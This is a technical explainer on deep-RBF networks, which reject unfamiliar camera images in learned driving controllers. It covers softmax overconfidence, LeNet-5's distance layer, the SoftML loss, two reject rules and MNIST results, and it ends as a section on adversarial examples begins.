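# Deep-RBF networks: one network that predicts and rejects unfamiliar inputs in learned driving controllers

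## Why a steering network can be confident about images unlike its training data

A deep-RBF network is a neural network for classification whose last layer measures distances. RBF stands for radial basis function, which is a function whose value depends only on the distance from some centre. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, turn an input x, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the feature vector f(x). The last layer holds one learned point per class, called a prototype, and computes how far f(x) lies from each. The network predicts the class whose prototype is nearest. If all the prototypes are far away, the system can reject the input instead of acting on it. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) revived the design for recognising handwritten digits, and *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical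 Systems* (Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey, 2021) applied it to a model car.

The car needs such a layer because an ordinary learned controller steers on an unfamiliar image as it would on any other. A learned controller is a trained network that turns sensor input into a control action, such as a steering angle. Engineers train it on a finite set of recordings, and the car will eventually encounter an image unlike any of them, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

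### One image in, one steering value out

The controller that Burruss and colleagues modified came from the chip maker NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) called it DAVE-2; later papers mostly write DAVE-II. It is an end-to-end system, meaning that a single network turns pixels into a steering command, with no separate modules for finding lanes or planning a path. An image from one front-facing camera passes through a fixed normalisation layer, five convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the picture) and three fully connected layers, which together have about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, though people usually describe the output as a steering angle. The engineers chose the inverse because a car going straight has an infinite turning radius, whereas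 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns.

By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in fog, rain and snow. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the driver's steering. Careful drivers rarely drift out of lane, so their recordings contain few views from a badly placed car. To fill this gap, the team added artificially shifted and rotated images, each labeled with the steering needed to bring the car back into position within two seconds. These images addressed one kind of unfamiliar input that the engineers could foresee.

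On a typical trip from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. It also drove ten miles of a divided highway without a human taking over.

Bojarski and colleagues also fed the network a picture of a forest with no road in it. The activations of the first two convolutional layers contained mostly noise. The remaining layers still turn that noise into a value of 1/r, because the network has no other kind of output, and nothing about the value distinguishes it from a command for a clear lane.

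A regression network like this has no confidence value, but a classifier does. Burruss and colleagues turned steering into classification by dividing the steering range into bins and training the network to pick one. The confidence of such a network can still be high on a picture of a forest.

### Softmax confidence and the length of the feature vector

In a standard classifier the last layer is linear. It computes a score for each class k,

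s_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k,

where w_k is a list of learned weights and b_k a learned constant, the bias. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)).

People call the largest p_k the network's confidence. If two classes have scores 2 and 1, the confidence in the first is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If both scores are ten times larger, at 20 and 10, the confidence rises to 0.99995.

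Softmax depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of −98 and −99 also give 0.73, and the output can't show that neither class fits. With a linear layer, the gap grows with the length of the feature vector. If we ignore the biases, making f(x) ten times longer in the same direction multiplies every score by ten, even if no training example is near the longer vector. *The Compact Support Neural Network* (2021) describes the same fault in single neurons. An ordinary neuron responds across half of its input space, no matter how far out the input is, while an RBF neuron responds only near its centre.

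Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens to whole networks with ReLU activations (functions that pass positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero) and a linear output layer, including convolutional and residual networks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is scaled up to αx, it therefore eventually enters one region and stays there as α grows. Each class score then changes at a constant rate, so the class whose score rises fastest increases its lead over the others, and its softmax confidence tends to 1.

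The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for any normally trained network. It holds for all x except a set of measure zero. The most important condition for driving is that the input space must be unbounded. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

Experiments suggest that this is only partly reassuring. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for three other networks. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the networks still assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them. Confidence was lower on less contrived inputs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs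 in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. Even 0.80 is high for a ten-class problem, where a blind guess would get 0.10.

Rescaling the scores before the softmax does not remove the network's high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and a confidence threshold does not reject these inputs because their confidence exceeds it. Hein and colleagues tried training on noise images as well, penalizing any confidence on them. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell to 0.10 on noise, as intended, and to 0.26 on images of house numbers. It stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of other classes. Noise seems to be a poor substitute for unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, as those of unfamiliar roads tend to do.

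Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found evidence on the other side in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight datasets, network outputs usually drifted towards a constant as inputs moved away from the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the mix of class frequencies in the training set. These results do not contradict the theorem, because scaling an input up lengthens its features, whereas the rotated digits and noisy photographs in the study produced shorter features in the later layers. The biases therefore dominated the output. The study also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead the network.

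For a controller trained on squared error, like DAVE-II, the constant would be the average steering command, which is close to straight ahead if left and right bends balance in the data. Kang and colleagues did not test steering, but if the pattern holds there, a car given an unfamiliar image would drive roughly straight and leave the road at the next bend, without the network signalling that the image was unfamiliar.

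### What distance changes

The paper by Hein and colleagues contains a second theorem, about classic RBF networks that act on the raw input. In these each class score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l a_kl · exp(−β‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from every training point all the bumps fade to nothing, all the scores approach zero, and softmax returns nearly equal probabilities. The theorem says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, K the number of classes, and A the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. If

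r² ≥ (1/β) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, β = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.16, and beyond it no class can have a probability above 0.11.

The guarantee does not carry over to deep-RBF networks, because they measure distance between feature vectors, and a feature extractor may map a very strange image to a point close to a prototype. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but think it is uncommon. Hein and colleagues listed a comparable theorem for neural networks as an important open problem, so the case for deep-RBF networks rests on experiments.

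### Ambiguity and lack of data

A classifier may abstain because of ambiguity or lack of data. A fork in the road is ambiguous when "left" and "right" are both reasonable commands, and the image lies between two classes that the network has learned well. In the forest, no command has any support because nothing in training looked like that. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the two kinds of abstention ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) traces the distinction to papers from 1993 and 1995, the first of which used the term "distance rejection" for lack of data. Training on more forest drives would fix the lack of data, but both commands would remain reasonable at the fork however often it was recorded.

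Softmax confidence falls when an input is ambiguous between classes. Two equal scores give 0.5, which a threshold will catch. Habib Zadeh and colleagues showed the effect on a toy problem with three clusters of points in a plane. They trained a small softmax network and rejected every point where its confidence fell below 0.9. This rejected the areas where the classes met, but the network still confidently labeled the parts of the plane that had no training points. When they gave the same network an RBF output layer, it rejected those empty regions too. They call this ability "rejection by lack of data", a phrase they credit to Bottou and Vapnik's *Local Learning Algorithms* (1992).

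Lee (1991) reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition Using K Nearest-Neighbor, Radial-Basis Function, and Backpropagation Neural Networks* that a conventional network could return "false positive" classifications when the input was not a digit. The RBF classifier in the same comparison had a similar error rate, and its confidence values were more useful for rejecting ambiguous inputs, but it needed more memory and classified inputs more slowly.

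### A separate monitor or a single network

Engineers can add a warning to a controller without changing it by running a second model beside it. This model, which Burruss and colleagues call an assurance monitor, receives the same camera image and checks only whether the image is familiar. It is often an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate monitor works with any predictor, including one already in service, and can be trained independently. But because it has no access to the predictor's mistakes, it may reject images that the controller would have handled well and accept others that the controller gets wrong. It also uses processor time and memory, which are limited on a small car's computer.

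The alternative is one network that both steers and rejects. Training can then shape both abilities together, and the image passes through one set of layers instead of two. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that building such a model requires close knowledge of the predictor and perhaps a new training algorithm. Using a deep-RBF network also requires changing the task from predicting a continuous steering value to predicting one of a handful of steering classes, which makes control coarser.

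Their survey distinguishes rejectors that use the predictor's output from rejectors that form one model with it, and a deep-RBF network has features of both. It calculates the reject output from the same class distances that give the prediction, but training sets those distances to support rejection as well as prediction. An engineer therefore cannot just add the layer to a trained DAVE-II and expect it to work.

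### Counting hits and false alarms

Comparing the two designs requires some measures of detection. Suppose a detector examines 1,100 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar images | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar, here 90 of 120, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar images that the detector flags, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%.

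Precision depends heavily on the proportion of unfamiliar images. If only 10 unfamiliar images were mixed with the same 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector would raise 9 correct flags and 30 wrong ones, and its precision would fall to 23%. The false alarm rate would stay at 3%, but DAVE-II processed 30 frames per second, so that rate would produce nearly one false alarm every second, too many for a car to stop at each one.

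These figures all come from one threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones, so researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) interpret the AUROC as the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the detector in the table gave only a yes or a no, and ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.935.

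Softmax confidence can still rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones when it is too high on the unfamiliar ones, and AUROC measures only this ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got a mean confidence of 91%, which is far too high for noise. Real digits tended to score even higher, so confidence separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected AUROC values from earlier papers, and most lie between 0.78 and 0.99. Any new detector has to beat this baseline, which requires no extra computation.

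A detector with a respectable AUROC can still accept too many unfamiliar images to be usable in a car. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.85 against images of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

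## The handwritten-digit classifiers: distance outputs, the training loss and the reject rule

Softmax confidence lets many unfamiliar images through because it only compares the classes with one another, whereas a distance layer compares the image with each class separately. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998 that reads handwritten characters, ended in a distance layer. Habib Zadeh and colleagues call LeNet-5 the first deep-RBF network, and their 2018 design generalises it.

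### LeNet-5 and its hand-drawn prototypes

LeNet-5 turns an image of 32 by 32 pixels into 84 features. Each feature passes through a scaled tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, so its value stays between −1.7159 and 1.7159. The output layer then computes the squared Euclidean distance from the features to the prototype W_k of each class k:

d_k(x) = ‖f(x) − W_k‖².

The number 84 comes from the prototypes, which the designers drew as bitmaps 7 pixels wide and 12 high, with +1 for one colour and −1 for the other. If two characters differ in m pixels, their prototypes are 4m apart in squared distance. A capital O, a small o and a zero have similar bitmaps, so a handwritten circle gets similar distances to all three, and a later stage that reads the whole word can choose between them. The designers saw little benefit in this for isolated digits. They also considered rejection,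 because an RBF unit responds only within a bounded region, and images that are not characters are more likely to fall outside it.

With fixed prototypes, the simplest loss is the average distance between an image's features and the prototype of its correct class. If training can also move the prototypes, this loss has a useless minimum, in which all the prototypes coincide and the feature extractor maps every image to that one point. Every distance is then zero and the network ignores its input. LeNet-5's second loss prevents this collapse. For an image of class y it is

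L = d_y + log(e^(−λ) + Σ_j e^(−d_j)),

where λ is a positive constant. The second term shrinks as the distances grow, so it pushes the prototypes away from images of other classes. The loss is also the negative logarithm of the output for class y if the outputs are

q_k = e^(−d_k) / (e^(−λ) + Σ_j e^(−d_j)).

These class outputs add up to less than one. The remainder, e^(−λ) divided by the same sum, is the output for what the designers called a "rubbish" class, meant for images that are not characters. LeNet-5's formula therefore already included a reject output, which is the largest output exactly when every distance exceeds λ.

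The constant e^(−λ) is easy to overlook, but without it the distance layer would be an ordinary linear layer. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which uses distances to learn new classes from a handful of examples, shows this by expanding the square:

−‖f(x) − W_k‖² = −‖f(x)‖² + 2W_k · f(x) − ‖W_k‖².

The term −‖f(x)‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in a softmax. This leaves a linear score with weights 2W_k and bias −‖W_k‖², which has the same fault as any other linear score.

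Suppose a single feature has class prototypes at 0 and 2, and an unfamiliar image lands at 10. The squared distances are 100 and 64. A plain softmax over the negative distances gives the second class a confidence within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. With the constant included and λ = 4, practically the whole output goes to the rubbish class. Adding a squared-distance layer but keeping the standard softmax therefore does not help the network reject unfamiliar inputs.

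The 1998 experiments measured how many test digits a classifier had to reject to bring its error rate down to 0.5%. Rejection was based on the gap between the two best classes, which detects ambiguity. Every test image was a digit, so the experiments did not test the rubbish class on strange images. One result did favour distances, as rejection improved but the error rate did not when the designers replaced the last layer of LeNet-4, a smaller relative of LeNet-5, with a nearest-neighbour classifier or with Bottou and Vapnik's local learning method.

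### Why softmax took over

LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 0.8% after training with distorted copies of the digits. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reported an error rate of 0.4% in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, using a simpler convolutional network trained with cross-entropy, the loss −log p_y that normally accompanies softmax. According to Habib Zadeh and colleagues, softmax replaced the RBF layer with this work, giving slightly better accuracy and faster training, and the RBF layer then disappeared from deep learning.

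However, Simard and colleagues mention neither RBF units nor softmax. They compared cross-entropy with squared error and found that cross-entropy trained faster. In a fully connected network, it also lowered the error from 0.9% to 0.7%. For the convolutional network, a new distortion of the training digits that imitates the wobble of a hand lowered the error from 0.6% to 0.4%. Their results therefore don't isolate the output layer's contribution.

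Convenience was probably the stronger reason. LeNet-5 needed hand-drawn prototypes, a carefully scaled tanh and a training procedure that estimated second derivatives. Simard and colleagues advertised a network that needed no such techniques. Habib Zadeh and colleagues add that LeNet-5's techniques suited MNIST in particular and were hard to apply to other data.

Distance layers have recently returned for other reasons. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced cross-entropy with a loss whose convergence point is a class centre. They report that models trained this way are easier to interpret and need less data to generalise. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) tries non-Euclidean distances in the same loss and notes that learning prototypes takes no more computation than learning a linear layer.

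Harmonic loss does not come with a reject rule, and its scale invariance, which is promoted as an advantage, would make it harder to add one. Multiplying all the distances by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so an image moderately far from two classes and an image extremely far from both can look the same. A network needs the absolute distances to reject an image for lack of data.

### A more general distance

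Habib Zadeh and colleagues define the distance to class k as

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀ f(x) + b_k‖_p^p.

Here f(x) is a list of n features, A_k is a learned matrix with n rows and l columns, and b_k is a learned list of l numbers. The layer computes z_k = A_kᵀ f(x) + b_k. If p = 1, d_k is the sum of the absolute values of z_k's components, and if p = 2, it is the sum of their squares. The network predicts the class with the smallest d_k. From here on, "distance" means d_k, even when it is a squared distance.

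LeNet-5's layer is the special case where p = 2, A_k is the identity matrix I and b_k = −W_k. If A_k is learned instead, each class can have its own measure of distance. For example, if images of the digit 1 vary a lot in one feature and hardly at all in another, training can give the first feature little weight and the second a lot. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also replaced the tanh units with ReLU.

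The number of columns l changes what a prototype is. With the identity matrix, or any invertible square matrix, there is exactly one feature vector at distance zero from the class, as the word "prototype" suggests. In the experiments n was 10, and l was 1, 2 or 5 whenever A_k was free. With l = 1 and p = 1, the formula becomes

d_k(x) = |a_k · f(x) + b_k|,

which is the absolute value of an ordinary linear score. The points at distance zero form a whole hyperplane, and the accepted region is a slab that extends to infinity. With l = 2 the points at distance zero form an eight-dimensional flat within the ten-dimensional feature space.

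Even with l = 1, the layer behaves differently from a linear classifier. Habib Zadeh and colleagues plotted the value inside the absolute-value signs for every MNIST test digit, with b_k set to zero. For each class, its own digits clustered around zero, and all the other digits lay on one side of them. A score far out on the empty side would count as even stronger evidence for the class in a linear classifier, but in the deep-RBF network it is a large distance, so the network can reject the input.

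### The ML loss and the SoftML loss

Training has to make the correct distance small and the others large. Metric learning, the branch of machine learning that learns distances from examples of similar and dissimilar objects, deals with much the same task, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues took their loss from there. For one image of class y, the ML (metric-learning) loss is

L_ML = d_y + Σ_(j≠y) max(0, λ − d_j).

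The first term pulls the image towards the prototype of its own class. Each wrong class adds a penalty only if its distance is below the margin λ. Collapsing all the distances to zero no longer minimises the loss, because every wrong class would then add λ.

The SoftML loss replaces the sharp corner at the margin with a smooth curve:

L_SoftML = d_y + Σ_(j≠y) log(1 + exp(λ − d_j)).

Suppose λ = 4 and the distances to three classes are 0.5, 6 and 7, with the first class correct. The ML loss is 0.5, because both wrong classes are past the margin. The SoftML loss is 0.68, because the wrong classes still add 0.13 and 0.05.

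Burruss and colleagues trained their car's network with SoftML, but the formula in their paper has the correct class's distance in both terms, which looks like a misprint. Training with the printed formula would produce a very different network. The loss would not depend on the distances to the wrong classes, and with ten classes it would be smallest when each image's distance from its own class's prototype was about 2.1 more than the margin.

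LeNet-5's loss mainly pushes away the nearest class, because its logarithmic term depends mostly on the smallest distance, while ML and SoftML push away every wrong class inside the margin. LeNet-5's pull towards the correct prototype has strength 1 − q_y, which shrinks once the correct class is clearly the best. For the distances 0.5, 6 and 7, this strength is only 0.035, whereas in SoftML it is still 1. SoftML therefore keeps tightening the cluster around a prototype after the classification is settled. This should help rejection, since tighter clusters allow a lower threshold without rejecting familiar images.

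### Where gradients can still vanish

A network learns by passing the gradient of the loss backwards through its layers. If the gradient shrinks to almost nothing on the way, the earlier layers stop learning. Habib Zadeh and colleagues say that people neglected deep-RBF networks because these networks were widely believed to have this problem. The group says the problem does not occur with its losses.

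The belief is easy to justify for a unit that outputs e^(−d). Its derivative with respect to d is −e^(−d), which at a distance of 20 is about −2 × 10⁻⁹. With a squared-error loss on that output, an image that starts far from its own prototype would hardly move. SoftML works with d itself, and its derivatives are

∂L/∂d_y = 1 and ∂L/∂d_j = −1 / (1 + exp(d_j − λ)) for each wrong class j.

The correct class pulls with the same strength at any distance. A wrong class pushes with a strength of nearly 1 well inside the margin, 0.5 at the margin and, when λ = 4, 0.12 at a distance of 6. By design, the push fades only once the wrong class is far enough away.

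The gradient of the loss with respect to the distances must then pass through the distance formula. With p = 2, the derivative of d_k with respect to z_k is 2z_k, which is zero at the prototype. This is harmless for the correct class, because the features are already where they should be. For a wrong class, the push away from the prototype is weakest when the features lie at the prototype, where it is most needed. With p = 1, each component of z_k contributes a derivative of +1 or −1, however small the component is. This may partly explain why Habib Zadeh and colleagues found that training converged faster with p = 1.

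The gradient then passes back through the feature extractor, where the loss does not prevent it from vanishing. A ReLU unit with a negative input passes back no gradient, and a tanh unit with an input of 3 passes back about 1% of it. Habib Zadeh and colleagues removed the tanh units for this reason, but Burruss and colleagues put a tanh layer back, directly before the RBF layer. Burruss and colleagues also reported that their network was difficult to train, which they blamed on the nonlinearity of the RBF units. They removed the fully connected layers to make training easier.

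### Deriving the reject output

SoftML can be read as the negative logarithm of an output, just like LeNet-5's loss. Taking exp(−L) for an image of class k gives the class output

q_k = e^(−d_k) · Π_(j≠k) 1 / (1 + exp(λ − d_j)).

It is large only if class k is near and all the other classes are far away. For an image that belongs to no class, Habib Zadeh and colleagues penalise every distance below the margin, so the loss is the sum of log(1 + exp(λ − d_j)) over all the classes. The same step then gives the reject output

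R = 1 / Π_j (1 + exp(λ − d_j)).

Each factor 1 / (1 + exp(λ − d_j)) rises from near 0 to near 1 as d_j, the distance to class j, increases past the margin λ. R is the product of these factors, so it approaches 1 only when every distance is well above λ.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues call these outputs probabilities but point out that they do not add up to one. The total can be far below one or above it. With λ = 4, for example, if one distance is zero and the others are infinite, the class output is 1 and the reject output is 0.018, for a total of 1.018. LeNet-5's outputs do add up to one.

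### Two reject rules that disagree

Habib Zadeh and colleagues reject an image when R is larger than every class output. Dividing q_k by R gives

q_k / R = e^(−d_k) + e^(λ − 2d_k),

and R is the largest output when this ratio is below 1 for the nearest class. Unless λ is small, the second term dominates, and it falls below 1 when d_k exceeds λ/2. The exact threshold for λ = 4 is 2.07. This largest-output rule depends only on the nearest distance, so it is the same as setting a limit on that distance directly. Habib Zadeh and colleagues use a separate value of λ for this step, which they can change after training to move the limit. They also mention that each class could have a limit of its own.

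Burruss and colleagues use a fixed-threshold rule instead. They reject an image when R reaches a rejection threshold γ, which they set to 0.6 for the car. Since R is a product of factors below 1, every factor must then be at least 0.6. If the other classes are so far away that their factors are practically 1, this requires

d_k ≥ λ + log 1.5 ≈ λ + 0.4.

If other classes are also close to the margin, the nearest one has to be even further away. With ten classes at equal distances, the required distance is about λ + 2.9.

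Here is how the two rules treat three images when there are three classes and λ = 4:

| Distances | Output of nearest class | Reject output R | Sum of all outputs | Largest-output rule | R ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 6, 7 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.53 | accept | accept |
| 3, 6, 7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.27 | reject | accept |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.83 | reject | reject |

The largest-output rule rejects the middle image as too far from its nearest class, but the fixed threshold accepts it. The two rules disagree partly because the outputs are not normalised. If we divide the middle row's outputs by their sum, the reject output becomes 0.84, and a threshold of 0.6 would reject the image too. A γ of 0.6 therefore does not mean a 60% chance that the image is unfamiliar, and an engineer has to choose γ by looking at the values of R on real images.

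The fixed threshold is also more lenient than the training loss. Training treats λ as far enough for an image that does not belong to a class, but the fixed threshold still accepts an image at that distance as a member if no other class is nearer. With squared Euclidean distances and a large λ, the accepted ball around an isolated prototype has about 1.4 times the radius that the largest-output rule allows, which in a space of ten features gives about 32 times the volume.

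Because R is a product over all the classes, several equally poor matches can also lower it enough for an image to be accepted. With λ = 4 and a threshold of 0.6, an image at distance 5 from one class and very far from the other two has R = 0.73 and is rejected. An image at distance 5 from all three classes has R = 0.39 and is accepted, although its nearest class is just as far away. The largest-output rule rejects both images.

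### Accuracy on MNIST

Habib Zadeh and colleagues compared the losses on MNIST, using the same small network with two convolutional layers and ten features each time. They switched rejection off for this comparison, as every test image was a digit. The same network with a softmax layer classified 99.06% of the test images correctly. The deep-RBF versions had these accuracies:

| Distance | SoftML loss | LeNet-5's loss |
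|---|---|---|
| p = 1, A_k = I | 98.35% | 98.61% |
| p = 1, l = 1 | 99.21% | 98.17% |
| p = 1, l = 2 | 99.23% | 98.93% |
| p = 1, l = 5 | 99.20% | 98.80% |
| p = 2, A_k = I | 98.35% | 97.18% |
| p = 2, l = 1 | 99.03% | 88.13% |
| p = 2, l = 2 | 99.00% | 93.64% |
| p = 2, l = 5 | 98.96% | 95.58% |

The ML loss did about as well as SoftML in most rows, and its best accuracy was 99.22%. The best SoftML result beat softmax by 17 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.17 percentage points. This lead is weak evidence because LeNet-5's designers estimated the uncertainty of error rates on this test set at about 0.1 percentage points, and because the SoftML result is the best of many variants.

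It also disappeared when Habib Zadeh and colleagues added random noise to the training images to make the networks harder to attack. With a noise level of 0.2, the softmax network reached 99.12% accuracy and the distance network 99.03%. With a noise level of 0.4, they reached 98.78% and 98.64%. The distance layer does not seem to have noticeably reduced accuracy on MNIST, provided that A_k was free.

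With identity matrices, accuracy was lower, at 98.35%. That is 165 errors, compared with 94 for softmax and 77 for the best SoftML network. For the car, Burruss and colleagues chose the identity matrix and squared Euclidean distance, one of the two least accurate SoftML variants in the table. A larger feature extractor may make up the difference, since the original LeNet-5 reached 99.05% with the same distance.

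In the variant closest to LeNet-5, with p = 2 and the identity matrix, LeNet-5's loss reached only 97.18% accuracy, far below what its designers had achieved with it. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the original network had a more powerful feature extractor and relied on tricks that they left out. Their results suggest that SoftML is easier to train without those tricks, but they don't establish that it is a better loss.

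Rejection reduces accuracy because some digits that the network would classify correctly are too far from their prototypes and are rejected. When Habib Zadeh and colleagues used the same λ in the reject rule as in training, accuracy fell to around 98%, and the network rejected roughly one in a hundred digits that it would have classified correctly. They did not measure how many unrelated images, such as letters or photographs, the network rejected. Their evidence for rejection due to lack of data comes from the toy problem with three clusters of points and a series of adversarial attacks, and they say that experiments with negative examples could provide more.

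### How much λ matters

Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that the choice of λ should not affect accuracy. If p = 1, multiplying λ, every A_k and every b_k by the same number α makes all the distances and the ML loss α times larger. The nearest class stays the same, so each network trained with one margin λ has an equivalent with any other margin. The same holds for p = 2 if A_k and b_k are multiplied by the square root of α instead. In their experiments, accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of λ. Burruss and colleagues cite this work when they state that λ has little effect on convergence and can be chosen arbitrarily.

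The argument has limits, some of which Habib Zadeh and colleagues mention. Training starts from random weights whose scale does not change with λ, so a poor λ can lead to a worse solution even if an equally good one exists. They chose λ and other settings for accuracy on a validation set, which gave a λ of 550 for the networks with a free A_k and 50 for those with the identity matrix. These values differ roughly tenfold, so they could not ignore λ in practice.

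The argument also applies only to the ML loss. The smooth bend in SoftML is a few units of distance wide whatever λ is, so changing λ changes the shape of the loss as well as its scale. The bend takes up much of the margin at λ = 4 but is negligible at λ = 550, where SoftML is practically the ML loss. That may be why the two losses gave such similar accuracies.

The width of the bend matters more for the reject output. With λ = 4 and the other classes far away, R reaches 0.6 at a distance of 4.4 and 0.9 at 6.2. With λ = 550, the corresponding distances are 550.4 and 552.2. Relative to λ, R then rises almost abruptly, so raising γ from 0.6 to 0.9 changes very little. Choosing a large λ therefore mostly fixes the rejection limit before γ is chosen.

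Finally, the network must be able to rescale the distances. A free A_k can do this. If A_k is the identity matrix, the last layer of the feature extractor can do it by producing larger features, as long as those features have no upper limit. In the car's network, A_k is the identity matrix and a tanh keeps the features between −1 and 1, so the network can't rescale the distances in either way.

With ten tanh features and prototypes within the same range, no squared distance can exceed 40. If λ were 50, every factor of R would be below 0.00005, and the fixed-threshold rule would never reject anything. Training could move the prototypes outside the range to increase the distances, but then no image's features could match its own prototype. A layer with many more features allows larger distances, so the problem need not arise on the car, but λ still has to suit the number of features.

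### What distance in feature space can guarantee

Hein and colleagues proved that a classic RBF network on raw pixels becomes less confident far from its training data. In the 1998 comparison with LeNet-5, such a network with 1,000 Gaussian units misclassified 3.6% of the MNIST digits, almost four times LeNet-5's error rate. Deep-RBF networks gain their accuracy by measuring distance between features rather than pixels, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on the features and on A_k.

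The best case is a ReLU feature extractor with an identity matrix. When an input x is scaled by a large enough factor t, its features take the form f(tx) = tv + c, with fixed v and c. The squared distance to every prototype then grows like t²‖v‖², R approaches 1, and either rule rejects the input. If v = 0, however, the features stop changing and the distances stop growing.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves a related result for classifiers with an extra class. In any network, confidence in the original classes can't become arbitrarily high, and in a ReLU network the extra class eventually dominates them as the input moves away from the data. Like the theorem about softmax, this result concerns inputs scaled without limit, and valid images can't be scaled that way.

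The argument can fail even for ReLU features if A_k is free and has only one or two columns. If v lies along the flat of points at distance zero from class k, then A_kᵀv = 0 and the distance to k does not grow, however far the features move. The most accurate network on MNIST, with l = 2, has eight such directions for each class.

Another weakness of setting b_k = 0 is that every class's flat then passes through the origin, so an image whose features are all zero has distance zero to every class, and neither rule would reject it. Unfamiliar images may well have short feature vectors, since Kang and colleagues found that rotated digits and noisy photographs produced them. Habib Zadeh and colleagues reported that dropping b_k did not affect accuracy on digits, but such a test can't reveal this problem.

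Tanh features cause a different difficulty, because they put an upper limit on every distance, however strange the input is. In LeNet-5, a feature can differ from its prototype's value by at most 2.7159, so no image can have a squared distance above about 620. Scaling an input up drives the tanh units towards their limits, and the features settle near a corner of the allowed range. Whether the network rejects the input depends on which corner. A corner whose signs match a LeNet-5 prototype is at a squared distance of only 43 from it, while one with all the signs reversed is at the maximum of 620. So a tanh network can still reject very strange images, but its architecture does not ensure that it will.

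An unfamiliar image may have the same features as a familiar digit. The MNIST network reduces 784 pixels to ten numbers, so many different images must share each feature vector. The ML and SoftML losses depend only on where the network maps the training images. If it maps a letter or a scribble to the features of a 3, the training loss is no higher, and the image's distance to class 3 is small at test time.

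Habib Zadeh and colleagues propose adding negative examples to the training set, using the loss that penalises every class within the margin. They also note that the set of possible negative images is too vast for any sample to cover. The noise images that Hein and colleagues trained on had the same limitation. Later networks constrain the feature extractor instead, so that different inputs get different features.

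## The digit classifiers and their successors under adversarial attack

The reject rule fails to catch an unfamiliar image if its features land close to a familiar class. Such images may rarely turn up by chance, but an attacker can search for them. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Habib Zadeh and colleagues relied mostly on adversarial examples to show that their networks can reject inputs.

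### Why small changes mislead a linear score

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced vulnerability to adversarial attack to linearity. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering the others. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, this moves the score by εmn. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the score moves by 3.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.14.

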